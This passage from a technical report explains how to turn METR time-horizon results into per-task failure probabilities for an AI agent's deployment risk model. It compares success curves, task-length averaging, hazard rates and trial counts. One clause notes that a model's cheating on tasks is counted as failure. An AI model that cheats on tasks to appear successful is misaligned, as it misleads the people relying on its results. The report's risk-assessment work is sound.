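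| Private tasks, common slope | 346 min | 65 min | 0.83 | 3% | 12% | 42% |

The 50% horizon differs by almost a third between the first two rows, but the failure probability for four-hour tasks is nearly the same. The two curves cross at about three and a half hours, where the data constrain them well. They differ more on short tasks, and the common slope cuts the failure probability for five-minute tasks by more than half. The choice of tasks has little effect on the failure probability at five minutes but adds about seven percentage points at four hours.

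If the common slope replaces β, the published 50% horizon has to change too, because the horizon that best fits the data gets shorter as the slope gets steeper. Keeping h50 at 719 minutes while raising β to 0.84 would lower the failure probability on four-hour tasks to 28%, well below both all-task fits.

### Are the 80% horizons ten times too long?

Jonas Moss raised a much larger objection in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026). Moss reanalysed the data with a model from educational testing and claimed that METR's 80% horizons overstate what agents can do by roughly a factor of ten. If that were true of Opus 4.6, its 80% horizon would be 7 minutes instead of 70. With the same 50% horizon, the slope would fall to 0.3, and the failure probability on five-minute tasks would rise from 5% to 18%.

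Moss's argument rests on how much tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. In his model, each task's difficulty depends partly on how long the task takes humans and partly on a random component. He found that the random component was large enough that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard for AI systems as an average task 4.7 times as long.

Because of this spread, "80% success on one-hour tasks" can mean two things. The *typical* success rate is the agent's success rate on a one-hour task of average difficulty. The *marginal* success rate is the agent's average success rate over all one-hour tasks.

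An invented example shows how far apart the two definitions can be. Suppose an agent's odds of solving a one-hour task of average difficulty are 7 to 1, a success rate of 88%. Suppose also that one-hour tasks come in two equally common kinds, one with odds twenty times better than average and the other with odds twenty times worse. The agent succeeds on 99% of the easier kind and 26% of the harder kind, so its marginal success rate, the average across both kinds, is 63%. This is well below 88% because the success rate on easier tasks can be at most 12 points above 88%, while the rate on harder tasks is 62 points below it. If the odds on an average task were even, the two success rates would be 95% and 5%, and both definitions would give 50%. This is why Moss objected to the 80% horizons and not to the 50% ones.

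Moss believed METR was reporting typical horizons. In his model, the best agents had a marginal 80% horizon of about 6 minutes, which he admitted sounded short. The model gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a typical 80% horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's original figure of about 15 minutes.

#### The replies

Kwa answered in the comments that METR's method is closer to the marginal definition, because the data near one hour include every attempt at every one-hour task, whether the task is easy or hard for an AI. METR could not have calculated a typical rate this way, because it never estimates the average difficulty of tasks of a given length.

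A model that gives each task its own difficulty has to average over those difficulties to produce a marginal rate. A model without per-task difficulties, like METR's, already includes their effect in its fitted curve, because a wide spread in difficulty makes the curve shallower.

The numbers were still disputed. For a model that Kwa took to be Claude Opus 4.5, Moss estimated a typical 80% horizon of about 110 minutes and a marginal one of about 5 minutes, while METR's estimate was 42 minutes. Kwa expected the true marginal horizon to lie between METR's figure and the typical one, because errors in the human times also make METR's curve too shallow. Barry agreed that the marginal definition was the right one. His own model, which averaged over difficulty, gave 80% horizons for recent models about twice as long as METR's.

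Barry suspected that the difference came from tasks whose human times were estimates. Moss used one measure of spread for all tasks, so errors in those estimates counted as real differences in difficulty and shortened the marginal horizon. Barry had treated estimated and measured times separately. Moss accepted that this could explain the difference.

Moss also conceded that he was wrong to say METR's original method gives typical rates. He did not accept that it gives marginal rates, and thought its 80% horizon might not clearly match either definition. He added that the human times in the public data contain too little information to settle the matter, so any estimate of an 80% horizon depends heavily on the analyst's prior assumptions. The summary at the top of his post still contains the tenfold claim and the explanation he withdrew, so someone who reads only the summary would be misled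 about the dispute.

Later work mostly supports METR's definition. Both Zhao and Fithian define the success curve as the marginal rate, the average success rate over tasks of a given length. Fithian also fitted a model with random differences in difficulty and averaged over them, as Moss said was necessary. For the strongest systems, the resulting curve was close to the common-slope logistic curve. If ignoring the spread in difficulty made METR's method wrong by a factor of ten, the two curves should have been far apart.

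#### Why the marginal rate is the right one

A per-demand failure probability is the chance of failure on a randomly drawn demand. The company cannot choose only tickets of average difficulty, and the hard ones cause a disproportionate share of its failures. In the invented case above, a model built on the typical rate would predict failure on 12% of one-hour tasks, but the agent fails on 37%.

The same question arises for horizons from other methods. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) estimates each task's difficulty from the results of many AI models, then converts difficulty into human time with a straight-line fit. Its horizon at a given success rate is the task length that corresponds to a particular difficulty. This is closer to a typical horizon because it does not average over the easier and harder tasks of that length. *BRIDGE* also counts a METR task as solved if a model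 succeeds in at least half of its attempts, so a task the model fails four times in ten is recorded as a success. This is reasonable for predicting human times for new benchmarks, which is the paper's purpose, but it removes failures that a risk model needs to count.

### Using both horizons with a check on the slope

The modeller should use both published horizons, because together they determine the slope of the agent's own success curve, and the 80% horizon fixes a point on that curve close to the tasks in most deployments. Both horizons should come from the same METR release, dated after the March 2026 correction. The modeller can then calculate the failure probability at each task length in the deployment.

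An analyst can check the result by repeating the calculation with a common slope and the shorter 50% horizon that goes with it. METR's run data are public, so anyone who can fit the curves can get both numbers for a particular agent. If an 80% horizon is missing and refitting is impractical, a slope of about 0.84 is a better default than one borrowed from another agent. For GPT-5.6 Sol, with cheating counted as failure, using this default instead of the slope of Opus 4.6 would lower the estimate for a four-hour task from 35% to about 30%.

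The common slope has predicted more accurately, and on that basis alone it could reasonably be the main estimate. The running example starts from the agent's own slope for two reasons. METR publishes the horizons needed to calculate it, so an assessor can reproduce the calculation in a minute. The agent's own slope also gives higher failure probabilities on the short tasks that make up most of the queue, and Opus 4.6 did fail some very easy tasks on which a steeper curve would predict near-certain success.

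The main estimates for the example are therefore 5%, 13% and 34%, with 2%, 9% and 35% as the alternative. If the difference would change the company's decision, the company would need to run the agent on a sample of its own five-minute and thirty-minute tickets, because choosing between formulas cannot resolve the difference.

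## Averaging the curve over a deployment's task lengths

A maintenance queue contains tasks of many lengths, but the event tree uses a single value of p. That value is the average of the curve's failure probabilities over the queue, weighted by how often each length occurs. The arithmetic takes a few lines in a spreadsheet. Finding out how long the tasks are is harder, and an error in those lengths can change p by more than the choice between two success curves.

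### The weighted sum and the integral

Sort the demands into bands by human time. If a share wᵢ of all demands falls in band i, and tasks in that band take a person about tᵢ, the failure probability is

p = Σ wᵢ · (1 − S(tᵢ))

The table works this out for the running example, using Claude Opus 4.6's own slope.

| Human time | Share of demands | Failure probability | Failures per 1,000 demands | Share of all failures |
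|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 60% | 4.9% | 30 | 29% |
| 30 minutes | 30% | 13.1% | 39 | 38% |
| 4 hours | 10% | 34.2% | 34 | 33% |
| All | 100% | 10.3% | 103 | 100% |

The agent should fail on about 10.3% of demands, and the longest tenth of the tasks accounts for a third of the failures. In the maintenance company's event tree, this failure probability, p, gives an expected loss of about $51,600 a year. With the common slope and its shorter 50% horizon, p falls to 7.3% and the four-hour tasks account for almost half of the failures.

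Real tasks do not come in three exact lengths. If lengths vary continuously, a density f(t) takes the place of the shares, where f(t) dt is the share of demands that take between t and t + dt. The sum becomes an integral over all lengths:

expected failure = ∫ (1 − S(t)) f(t) dt

A company that has a list of tickets with their lengths can calculate 1 − S(t) for every ticket and average the results, without using bands or a density. For a mix like the one in the example, a random sample of 100 tickets would give the average to within about 1.7 percentage points, 95% of the time. That margin covers only sampling error, not errors in the ticket lengths or the curve.

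Bands are accurate enough if they are fairly narrow on a logarithmic scale. For example, if task lengths are spread evenly on that scale between 15 and 60 minutes, the average failure probability is 13.4%. The band's geometric midpoint, 30 minutes (the square root of 15 × 60), gives 13.1%, while the ordinary midpoint, 37.5 minutes, gives 14.7%. A band such as "more than two hours" needs an upper limit before either midpoint can be calculated.

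Anthropic (2026) published a similar sum in the January edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its Claude models. The report defines "effective AI coverage" as the percentage of a worker's day that Claude can perform successfully. This percentage is the sum of success rates for different tasks, each weighted by the task's share of working time.

Those weights would be wrong for the event tree. It multiplies p by the number of tickets, so each ticket has to count once. Weighting by time would give the four-hour tasks two thirds of the total weight and raise the failure figure from 10.3% to 26.5%. The higher figure is the share of work hours that belongs to failed tasks, which could help a manager decide how many developers to keep on hand.

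### Why one typical length gives the wrong answer

Reading the curve at a single typical task length, instead of averaging over all the lengths, can give the wrong failure probability. In the example, the mean task length is 36 minutes, where the curve gives a failure probability of 14.4%, about two fifths too high. The median is five minutes, where the curve gives 4.9%, less than half the correct value. In the event tree, using the mean would put the yearly loss at $72,000, and using the median would put it at $25,000.

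Evaluating the curve at the mean task length overstates the average failure probability because the curve rises quickly over the first few minutes and more slowly after that. The 25 minutes between 5 and 30 minutes add about 8 percentage points, while the 210 minutes between 30 minutes and 4 hours add only 21. A curve that keeps flattening is concave, and the average of a concave curve's values is at most its value at the average (Jensen's inequality). A few four-hour tasks raise the mean length a lot but raise the average failure probability proportionally much less.

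The failure curve is concave in t at every length if the slope β is 1 or less. None of Zhao's slopes for the most capable models is much above 1, so using the mean length will overstate p for nearly all of them. For an agent with a much steeper slope, the failure curve would start flat and then bend upwards, and using the mean length could overstate or understate p.

Plotted against log t, the curve bends the other way and is convex below the 50% horizon. Doubling a task from 5 to 10 minutes adds 2.3 percentage points to the failure probability, while doubling it from two to four hours adds 8.6. The inequality therefore reverses, and reading the curve at the average of the logarithms understates the average failure probability. In the example, that average corresponds to the geometric mean length of 12.6 minutes, where the curve gives 8.3%.

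The median does worse than the geometric mean because it ignores how long the long tasks are. Six in ten demands take five minutes, so the median would still be five minutes even if the longest tenth took a month each. Deployments with many small requests and a few large ones are common, and there the length of a typical task is a poor guide to where the failures come from.

### An approximation for lognormal lengths

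Sometimes an analyst knows only roughly how long tasks are and how much they vary. Such quantities are commonly assumed to follow a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithm of task length follows a bell curve. The distribution has two parameters, the median length m and the standard deviation s of the natural logarithm of length.

The integral then has no exact closed form, but statisticians have a standard approximation for averaging a logistic curve over a normal distribution. It replaces the logistic curve with a cumulative normal curve of nearly the same shape, for which the integral is easy, and then converts back. Applied to the success curve, it gives

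p ≈ 1 / (1 + (h/m)^(β/k)), where k = √(1 + πβ²s²/8)

This is the original failure formula evaluated at the median task length, with the slope β divided by k. A wider spread of task lengths increases k and makes the effective slope, β/k, shallower. An agent whose horizon is well above the median task length then fails more often.

As a check, we can use a lognormal distribution with the same average and spread of log length as the running example. Its median is 12.6 minutes and s is 1.27, so a task one standard deviation above the median takes about 3.6 times as long. With h at 719 minutes and β at 0.595, k is 1.106. The approximation then gives 10.2%, and numerical integration gives 10.1%. Both are close to the 10.3% from the three bands, even though the lognormal spreads tasks over a continuous range of lengths and the bands use only three.

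The agreement suggests that p depends mainly on the centre and spread of the log lengths, at least for a mix like this one. An analyst who plans to limit task length should use the sum, because a lognormal distribution has no upper limit.

### The company's own tickets

The best source of f(t) is the company's own work, but past tickets and timesheets can mislead. The times they record need to be lengthened to match METR's scale, and they include work that people do not pass to an agent.

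METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) describes both parts of this problem. People use AI on the tasks where they expect it to help, so the delegated tasks are not a random sample of the old queue. They also use it for work that nobody would have done before, such as tools that are merely nice to have, and last year's tickets would not include that work. In one set of eight code changes that METR examined, a staff member counted 3.5 as work they would not have done without AI. In a survey of Anthropic's employees, 27% of the work done with Claude fell into this category.

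A short pilot avoids most of this. For a few weeks, the company can record every task people give the agent, including those that fail or are abandoned, and then estimate how long each task in a random sample would take a newcomer. It should draw the sample before checking which tasks succeeded, because long tasks are more likely to fail and a sample of only finished work would miss many of them.

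### Estimates by developers and by models

Someone still has to estimate the length of each sampled task, and people are not very good at this. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) used 1,000 tickets from open-source projects for which developers had estimated the time in advance and then tracked the time they spent. Although these developers knew the code and had seen how long similar tickets took, the rank correlation between their estimates and the tracked times was 0.50, where 1 would mean that they had put the tickets in exactly the right order.

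Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a rank correlation of 0.44 on the same tickets from the title and description alone. That is close to the developers' figure, but Claude overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones. Adding ten worked examples to the prompt did not clearly help, because the rank correlation fell to 0.39 while another measure of agreement improved slightly. Anthropic also found that Claude's estimates under different wordings of the question correlated at 0.89 or higher. This shows that the estimates are stable, though they may still be inaccurate.

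Squeezing task lengths towards the middle can have little effect on p. Suppose a model's estimates halve every task's distance from thirty minutes on a logarithmic scale. The five-minute tasks then appear to take 12 minutes and the four-hour tasks 85 minutes. The calculated p is 11.0% instead of 10.3%, because overestimating failures on the short tasks nearly offsets underestimating them on the long ones. But the four-hour tasks appear to cause only 20% of the failures instead of 33%, so a company deciding whether to keep long tasks away from the agent would underestimate the benefit.

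Errors in the estimated task lengths do not cancel if they all go in the same direction. If every estimate is twice the true length, the calculated p rises from 10.3% to 14.3%, and if every estimate is half the true length, it falls to 7.3%, which happens to be the same result as switching to the common slope.

A model can estimate task length more accurately when it is given a record of the whole job instead of just a ticket's title. METR gave GPT-5 condensed records, including code changes, of 5,305 coding sessions by seven of its staff and had it estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. The estimates were on average within a factor of two to three of human estimates, with a correlation of 0.83 on a logarithmic scale. However, METR had only 34 human estimates for comparison, and GPT-5's estimate was longer in most of those cases.

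Using METR's method to find f(t) would require two changes to the prompt. The prompt specifies an experienced engineer with full context, whereas METR's time horizons are based on people who are new to the project. It also assigns failed and rejected work a length of zero, because METR was measuring the time saved by successful output. In a risk model, a task that the agent failed must keep its full length, or the average will leave out some of the demands most likely to fail.

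The maintenance company could reasonably have developers or a model sort about 100 sampled tickets into bands by estimated length, then pay newcomers to complete a few from each band. If the newcomers take twice as long as estimated on average, the company can double the estimates. A dozen timed attempts can reveal an error that affects all the estimates, though they won't correct mistakes in how the tickets are ordered by length.

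### Published averages

Before a deployment starts, there may be no tickets to sample, so a modeller might use published figures from other people's use instead. In the January edition of the Economic Index, Claude estimated how long a competent professional would need for the tasks in a million conversations on the consumer service Claude.ai and a million records from Anthropic's API, which companies use to build Claude into their own software. The data came from one week in November 2025. The mean estimate was 3.1 hours for Claude.ai and 1.7 hours for the API.

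The March edition (Anthropic, 2026), which covered a week in February, found that the Claude.ai mean had fallen by about two minutes. PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening* (2026) gives the new figure as 183.77 minutes, which is more precise than the underlying estimates can support. The main text of Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) does not give a newer mean. Anthropic's earlier study of 100,000 Claude.ai conversations put the average at about 90 minutes, half the later figure. That study used the median estimate for each type of task, which gives less weight to very long conversations and may explain part of the gap.

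A more basic limitation of these averages is that they aren't measured per demand. Each API record is one request and its response, sometimes from the middle of a longer session, and nothing in the data links it to earlier exchanges. By February, a large share of API traffic came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which splits a job into many smaller calls that the Index labels as separate tasks. Conversely, one Claude.ai conversation can contain several tasks.

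Even a perfectly measured mean task length would not determine p, because p also depends on how much the lengths vary. Suppose that demands in some deployment average 1.7 hours. If every task took exactly that long, Claude Opus 4.6's curve would give a failure probability of 24%. If the lengths were lognormal with the spread used above (s = 1.27), the probability would be 19%. With the same mean but s = 2, most tasks would be short and the probability would drop to 13%.

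A histogram of human time would settle this. According to Delphina's *Anthropic Economic Index*, a guide to the public dataset, the data include distribution histograms as well as averages. Anyone who wants to use the Index for f(t) should check whether one of them covers human time, and should treat Claude.ai and the API separately because they serve different users.

The people in these data also chose which tasks to bring to Claude. This selection is a problem when one company borrows another's mix of tasks, but not for a deployment that is already running, because p should describe the tasks that people choose to hand over. The selection affects the success rates in Anthropic's traffic as well as the task lengths.

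### Limiting the length of tasks

The company can use its bands to calculate how a change in the mix of tasks would affect p. Moving a share of demands from one band to another changes p by that share times the difference between the two bands' failure probabilities. If the four-hour tasks double to 20% of demands and the five-minute tasks fall to 50%, p rises from 10.3% to about 13.2%. The expected loss rises by more than a quarter, even though the agent and the number of tickets are the same.

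A cap on task length has the opposite effect. Suppose the company gives the agent no task longer than its 80% horizon of 70 minutes. The four-hour tasks drop out, two thirds of the remaining demands take five minutes and one third take thirty, and p falls to 7.7%. The agent's success rate is then about 92%, higher than the 80% it would achieve on 70-minute tasks, because the remaining tasks are all well below the cap.

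The cap depends on knowing a task's length before anyone has done it. Developers' estimates matched the tracked times poorly, so some long tasks will get past the cap. If a fifth of the four-hour tasks get past it, p is 8.2%. People also have to do the work the agent no longer does, and any comparison of total risk should include their mistakes.

Splitting long tasks is a less reliable way to stay under the cap. Suppose the company divides each of its 100 four-hour tickets into eight half-hour pieces, and the pieces are as hard as other half-hour tasks. The agent would fail on about 105 of the 800 pieces, compared with 34 of the original tickets. The number of demands also grows, to 1,700, so p is almost unchanged at 10.2%, but total failures rise from 103 to 174.

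Splitting a task can still be worthwhile. If someone checks each piece, they can stop a fault before the next piece builds on it, and a failed half-hour piece takes less time to redo than a failed half-day ticket. The person who planned the split may also have done the hardest part of the task. But a stable p is not evidence that splitting is worthwhile, and the company has to use the new number of demands in the event tree.

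### When people hand over longer tasks

A mix of task lengths measured today may become outdated, because people change what they ask for as agents improve. The failure formula depends only on the ratio t/h. If a new model doubles the 50% horizon with the same slope, and the tasks stay the same, p in the running example falls from 10.3% to 7.3%. If people then hand over tasks twice as long as before, p returns to 10.3%. If the tasks become three times as long as before, p rises to 12.5%, so the better agent fails more often than the old one did.

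Anthropic noted in the January edition that a more capable model might not show higher success rates in its data, because users may bring it harder versions of similar tasks. Later editions contain some evidence of this shift. In March, Anthropic found that people who had used Claude for at least six months brought tasks that required more education, though this may be because early adopters are more technical. The June edition reports that sessions increasingly consist of long-running work by agents. The median session that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in Anthropic's chat and office products, but a single human prompt in Claude Code. Someone who switches to Claude Code may therefore replace a series of small requests with one large one, even if the work is the same.

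The company might also give agents more work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive agents there worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. This is evidence that employees are delegating more, but it doesn't show that the tasks are longer. More delegation could still affect another part of the event tree, the chance that a reviewer misses a fault. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced, and a reviewer with that much to read may miss more than one fault in ten.

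Drift can also shorten tasks. Mean task length on Claude.ai fell slightly between November and February as new, more casual users signed up and coding work moved to the API. A company that opens its agent to more departments could similarly get many more short requests, which would lower p.

Recounting the bands every month or so would catch either kind of change. The longest tasks deserve the most attention because a few of them can raise p a lot. If 5% of demands moved from five-minute tasks to 40-hour ones, p would rise to 13.4%, about as much as if the share of four-hour tasks doubled. The curve is also much less certain at 40 hours because METR's original suite had no tasks that long.

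## Estimating rare failures on short tasks

The curve is also uncertain at its other end, where tasks are short and failures are rare. Many safety questions concern such tasks. A company that lets an agent restart servers or approve small refunds gives it many short tasks, often without a reviewer. At 100,000 tasks a year, a failure rate of 1 in 100 means 1,000 failures, and a rate of 1 in 10,000 means 10.

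METR did not design its suite to tell these two agents apart. In his January 2026 note for METR, Kwa wrote that benchmark developers mostly write tasks that models cannot do yet but may manage in a year or two. The shortest tasks in the suite, single-step actions of up to 30 seconds, mainly help to place early models such as GPT-2. Kwa considers them lower in quality than some easy benchmarks from other fields. Their lower quality does little harm to the trend, because it hardly matters whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. It matters more to a risk modeller, who would rely on these tasks for the failure rate itself.

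Because there is so little evidence about rare failures, estimates of their probability depend mostly on the formula. On tasks much shorter than the 50% horizon, the logistic curve's failure probability is close to (t/h)^β. At Claude Opus 4.6's slope, tasks must be nearly 50 times shorter for the failure rate to fall tenfold. The data don't show whether this pattern continues down to failure rates of 1% or 0.1%.

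Errors in the human times make this end of the curve even less reliable. METR estimated in its March study that 80% of researchers' guesses at a task's length are within a factor of four of the true value. If someone records a twenty-minute task as a five-minute one, the agent's failures on it count toward its failure rate on five-minute tasks, which makes short tasks look riskier than they are.

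### Four curves and their tails

The logistic curve, S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), assumes only that the odds of failure grow by a fixed factor each time task length doubles, and it isn't based on any theory of how agents fail.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve with a mechanism behind it. He borrowed it from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. Its central quantity is the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far. Ord assumed that this rate is constant, as it is for a radioactive atom. The success probability then falls exponentially:

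S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

The 50% horizon h acts as a half-life, so an agent has a 50% chance of completing a task of length h and a 25% chance of completing one of length 2h. A task made of many steps would behave this way if every step had to succeed, each carried the same small risk of failure, and the agent could not recover from a mistake.

Hamilton (2026) allowed the hazard rate to change as a task goes on. He used the Weibull curve, which engineers also use for the lifetimes of machine parts:

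S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^κ)

The scale s is the task length at which success has fallen to 37%, and the shape κ (kappa) controls how the hazard rate changes during a task. At κ = 1 the rate is constant, which gives Ord's curve. The rate rises if κ is above 1, as for a part that wears out, and falls if κ is below 1, as when faulty parts break early and the rest last for years.

The fourth curve comes from METR's March study. It is a logistic curve with a ceiling, so that some failures remain however short the task:

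S(t) = c / (1 + (t/g)^β), with c = 0.995

Here g is the task length at which success falls to half the ceiling. Barry based the ceiling of 0.995 loosely on human reliability research, which suggests that people fail at trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. He noted that he had not considered the exact value carefully. The 0.5% failure rate on the easiest tasks is therefore an assumption about agents based on research about people.

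Both horizons of the running example fit on each of these curves except the exponential, which has only one parameter. For the Weibull,

κ = ln(ln 2 / ln 1.25) / ln(h50/h80)

which gives a shape of 0.49 and a scale of 1,527 minutes. METR's own Weibull fit to the data for Opus 4.6 has nearly the same horizons, about 670 and 68 minutes once its correction for noise is undone. For the ceiling curve, g is 731 minutes and β is 0.60. The table gives the failure probabilities that follow, with the exponential curve set to match the 50% horizon.

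| Curve | 5 minutes | 30 minutes | 4 hours | Task mix | 10 seconds | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 4.9% | 13.1% | 34.2% | 10.3% | 0.7% | 19 seconds |
| Logistic with ceiling | 5.2% | 13.2% | 34.2% | 10.5% | 1.1% | 7 seconds |
| Weibull | 6.0% | 13.7% | 33.4% | 11.1% | 1.2% | 7 seconds |
| Exponential | 0.5% | 2.9% | 20.7% | 3.2% | 0.02% | 10 minutes |

For the task mix, the three curves that match both horizons agree to within a percentage point, because most of the failures come from tasks between or near those horizons. The curves start to separate on ten-second tasks, where the Weibull's failure probability is 1.7 times the logistic's.

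The exponential curve is far from the others everywhere. Using it would cut the estimate of the maintenance company's expected loss from $51,600 a year to $16,000. It also implies an 80% horizon of 232 minutes, when METR's figure is 70. Fitting it through METR's 80% horizon raises the failure probability for the task mix to 9.0%, but puts the 50% horizon at 217 minutes instead of 719. Ord's assumption of a constant hazard rate predicts that the 80% horizon will be about a third of the 50% horizon. This was reasonable for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model he examined most closely, whose ratio was a quarter. For Opus 4.6 the ratio is about a tenth, so a modeller should not use the exponential curve for it.

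### Hamilton's fits and Ord's change of mind

Hamilton fitted the Weibull and logistic curves to METR's data in January 2026 and repeated the analysis in February, when new data came out. The Weibull shape parameter was below 1 for every AI model. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people who attempted the same tasks. Larger models failed less often overall, but their shape parameters were no lower than those of smaller models. Hamilton interpreted the low human value to mean that people who get through the first few minutes of a task rarely fail later, whereas AI models keep making random errors.

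In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026, Ord accepted Hamilton's result and gave up the constant hazard rate. He was persuaded because the Weibull curve's shape parameter was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since the Weibull includes the exponential as a special case and so always fits at least as well. He concluded that agents do worse on short tasks than his earlier curve implied, and better on tasks beyond their 50% horizon.

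Choosing between the Weibull and the logistic is harder. In Hamilton's comparison, each curve fitted better for seven models, and a measure that combined all the models slightly favoured the logistic. METR also found little difference between them when it tested on task families left out of the fit. Two curves can fit almost equally well and still give different estimates of rare failures, because nearly all the data come from task lengths where failure is common.

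Ord reported that the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as the logistic's. He slightly preferred the Weibull as the more plausible curve in advance, but called 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". Hamilton described gaps of tenfold and a hundredfold at higher success rates, but his post gives both for 99.9%, so one must be a misprint.

In the running example, the gap at 99% is much smaller, at 19 seconds versus 7, or 2.7-fold. Hamilton fitted each curve to the raw results separately, so his curves can already differ at the 80% horizon, while the curves in the table have to match there. For them to show a 20-fold gap at 99%, the 50% horizon would have to be more than 1,000 times as long as the 80% horizon.

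The 99% horizon of Opus 4.6 is still uncertain despite the smaller gap, because the choice of slope matters more than the choice between these two curves. With the common slope and its shorter 50% horizon, the logistic gives a 99% horizon of about two minutes instead of 19 seconds, and a failure probability on a ten-second task of 0.1% instead of 0.7%. The agent's own slope gives a 99.9% horizon of 0.4 seconds, which is shorter than any task a person might delegate.

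### What a falling hazard rate can mean

Zhao argues that the data behind Hamilton's shapes below 1 cannot show that an agent becomes safer as it gets further into a task, because METR never observes the same task at two lengths. A success curve compares five-minute tasks with different tasks that take four hours. It can flatten because the hazard rate falls within each task, or because some tasks are riskier per minute than others.

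To illustrate the second explanation, suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a half-life of ten hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. The hazard rate is constant within each task. Averaged over both kinds, 27% of runs fail in the first half hour. Of the runs that remain, 19% fail in the second half hour. In the fifth half hour, 6.5% of the runs still going fail. The failure rate falls because most runs on hard tasks have already failed, leaving mostly runs on easy ones, not because the agent has improved.

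Demographers have long known this effect in death rates, and Ord warned of it in a footnote to his 2025 paper. Zhao proved that a logistic horizon curve with a slope of 1 or less can always arise from tasks that each have a constant hazard rate. More generally, if every task follows a Weibull curve with the same shape k, and tasks differ only in how risky they are, then a logistic curve with slope β is compatible with every value of k from β upwards. For Opus 4.6, k could be anything from about 0.6 upwards, so the hazard rate within each task could be falling, constant or rising. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazard rates and fitted one Weibull curve to the pooled results, he got a shape of 0.53, which looks like a strongly falling rate.

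This criticism doesn't affect the average failure probability over the deployment, which depends on how often the agent fails on tasks of each length. The success curve estimates that rate whatever causes the failures. The agent has a 34% chance of failing a randomly drawn four-hour ticket, whether it gets worse as it works, recovers from mistakes or cannot do a third of such tickets at all.

### Splitting tasks and checking them midway

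Conclusions about changing the task are less certain. If a four-hour task is split into eight half-hour pieces, the agent starts fresh eight times, and whether that helps depends on how the hazard rate changes during the task.

Zhao's model can be used to estimate how much. In it, the chance that an agent succeeds r times in a row on a task of length t equals its chance of succeeding once on a task of length r^(1/k) · t. If each of the eight pieces of a ticket is as hard per minute as the whole ticket, the same formula gives the chance that all eight succeed. All the results below use Opus 4.6's success curve.

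| Hazard rate within a task | k | Tickets with at least one failed piece |
|---|---|---|
| Falling | 0.6 | 54% |
| Constant | 1 | 34% |
| Rising | 1.9 | 22% |

When the tickets are left whole, 34% of them fail. Splitting them raises the failure rate sharply in the first case, leaves it unchanged in the second and cuts it by a third in the last. In all three cases an average of 13% of the pieces fail, but the failures cluster differently. If the eight pieces of a ticket were as independent as unrelated half-hour tasks, 68% of tickets would contain a failed piece. The horizon curve is the same in every case, so the company cannot tell from it whether to split its tickets.

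The value of a midway check is just as unclear. Half-hour tasks fail 13% of the time. If the first half hour of a four-hour ticket goes wrong as often as a complete half-hour task, a check at that point would find a fault in 13% of tickets, but this assumption cannot be tested with horizon data. If all four-hour tickets were instead equally hard and had a constant hazard rate, only 5% would have gone wrong by then.

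A developer also shouldn't stop watching an agent just because the first hour went well. In the invented case above, a good first hour suggests that the task is probably easy. But if the developer already knows the task is hard, they learn nothing from the good hour, because the agent still has a 50% chance of failing in the next half hour.

### Evidence that the hazard rate rises

Repeated runs of the same task can help because they show how much tasks differ. If the agent always solves some tasks and never solves the others, two runs of the same task always agree. The more outcomes vary between runs of the same task, the less of the curve's shape comes from differences between tasks. Zhao used this to estimate k for METR's models. For Opus 4.6 he got about 1.9, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.1 to 3.4, which points to a rising hazard rate. No model in the data had an interval entirely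 below 1, so the repeated runs don't support a falling rate.

Two of Zhao's checks weaken the evidence for a rising rate. When he compared only runs that METR had launched in different batches, to avoid faults that affect a whole batch, the interval for Opus 4.6 included a constant rate. When he kept only tasks that people had been timed on, the intervals for all of the ten strongest models in the current data included a constant rate. He also points out that k above 1 could mean that tasks' difficulty for AI grows faster than the time they take people, even if the agent doesn't change as it works.

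Experiments that vary the length of one kind of task avoid some of these problems. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) ran nine language models on artificial tasks with 2 to 32 steps, such as tracking account balances or following a chain of links with a search tool. The share of correct steps fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. Mittal concluded that the hazard rate rises as a run goes on.

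That fall is poor evidence for the claim, because Mittal also found that agents rarely recover from an error. The hazard rate covers only runs that have not failed yet, whereas the share of correct steps includes runs that went wrong earlier. Suppose an agent has a constant 3% chance of making its first error at each step and gets every later step wrong. Over 30 steps, its share of correct steps would fall from 85% in the first third to 46% in the last, even though the hazard rate stays constant.

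The link-following task provides better evidence. DeepSeek-V3, one of the strongest models in the study, succeeded every time with two or four steps, 67% of the time with eight and 27% with 16. A constant hazard rate that gives 67% success at eight steps would give 82% at four and 45% at 16. Several other models did well on the short chains and then dropped even more sharply. But the success rates are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that each is based on only 15 trials, and the nine models are mostly small or old.

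Mittal's projections for real benchmarks should not go into a risk model. They give a 42% chance of completing eight steps at an average success rate of 0.61 per step, but 0.61^8 is about 2%.

Together, the two studies make a steadily falling hazard rate less likely than Hamilton's fits suggested, but they do not show that the rate rises. Zhao recommends running agents repeatedly on the same tasks cut off at several lengths. A company that wants to split its tickets or add checkpoints could do this on a small scale by randomly giving the agent some tickets whole and others in pieces, then comparing how many finished tickets are faulty in each group.

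### How many trials a low failure rate needs

A company can estimate a rare failure rate by counting failures in repeated trials instead of extrapolating a curve. If an agent's true failure probability is p and trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n, which is 5% when n is about 3/p. A company that sees no failures in 3/p trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below p. It needs about 300 trials without a failure to support a rate below 1%, 3,000 for 0.1% and 30,000 for 0.01%.

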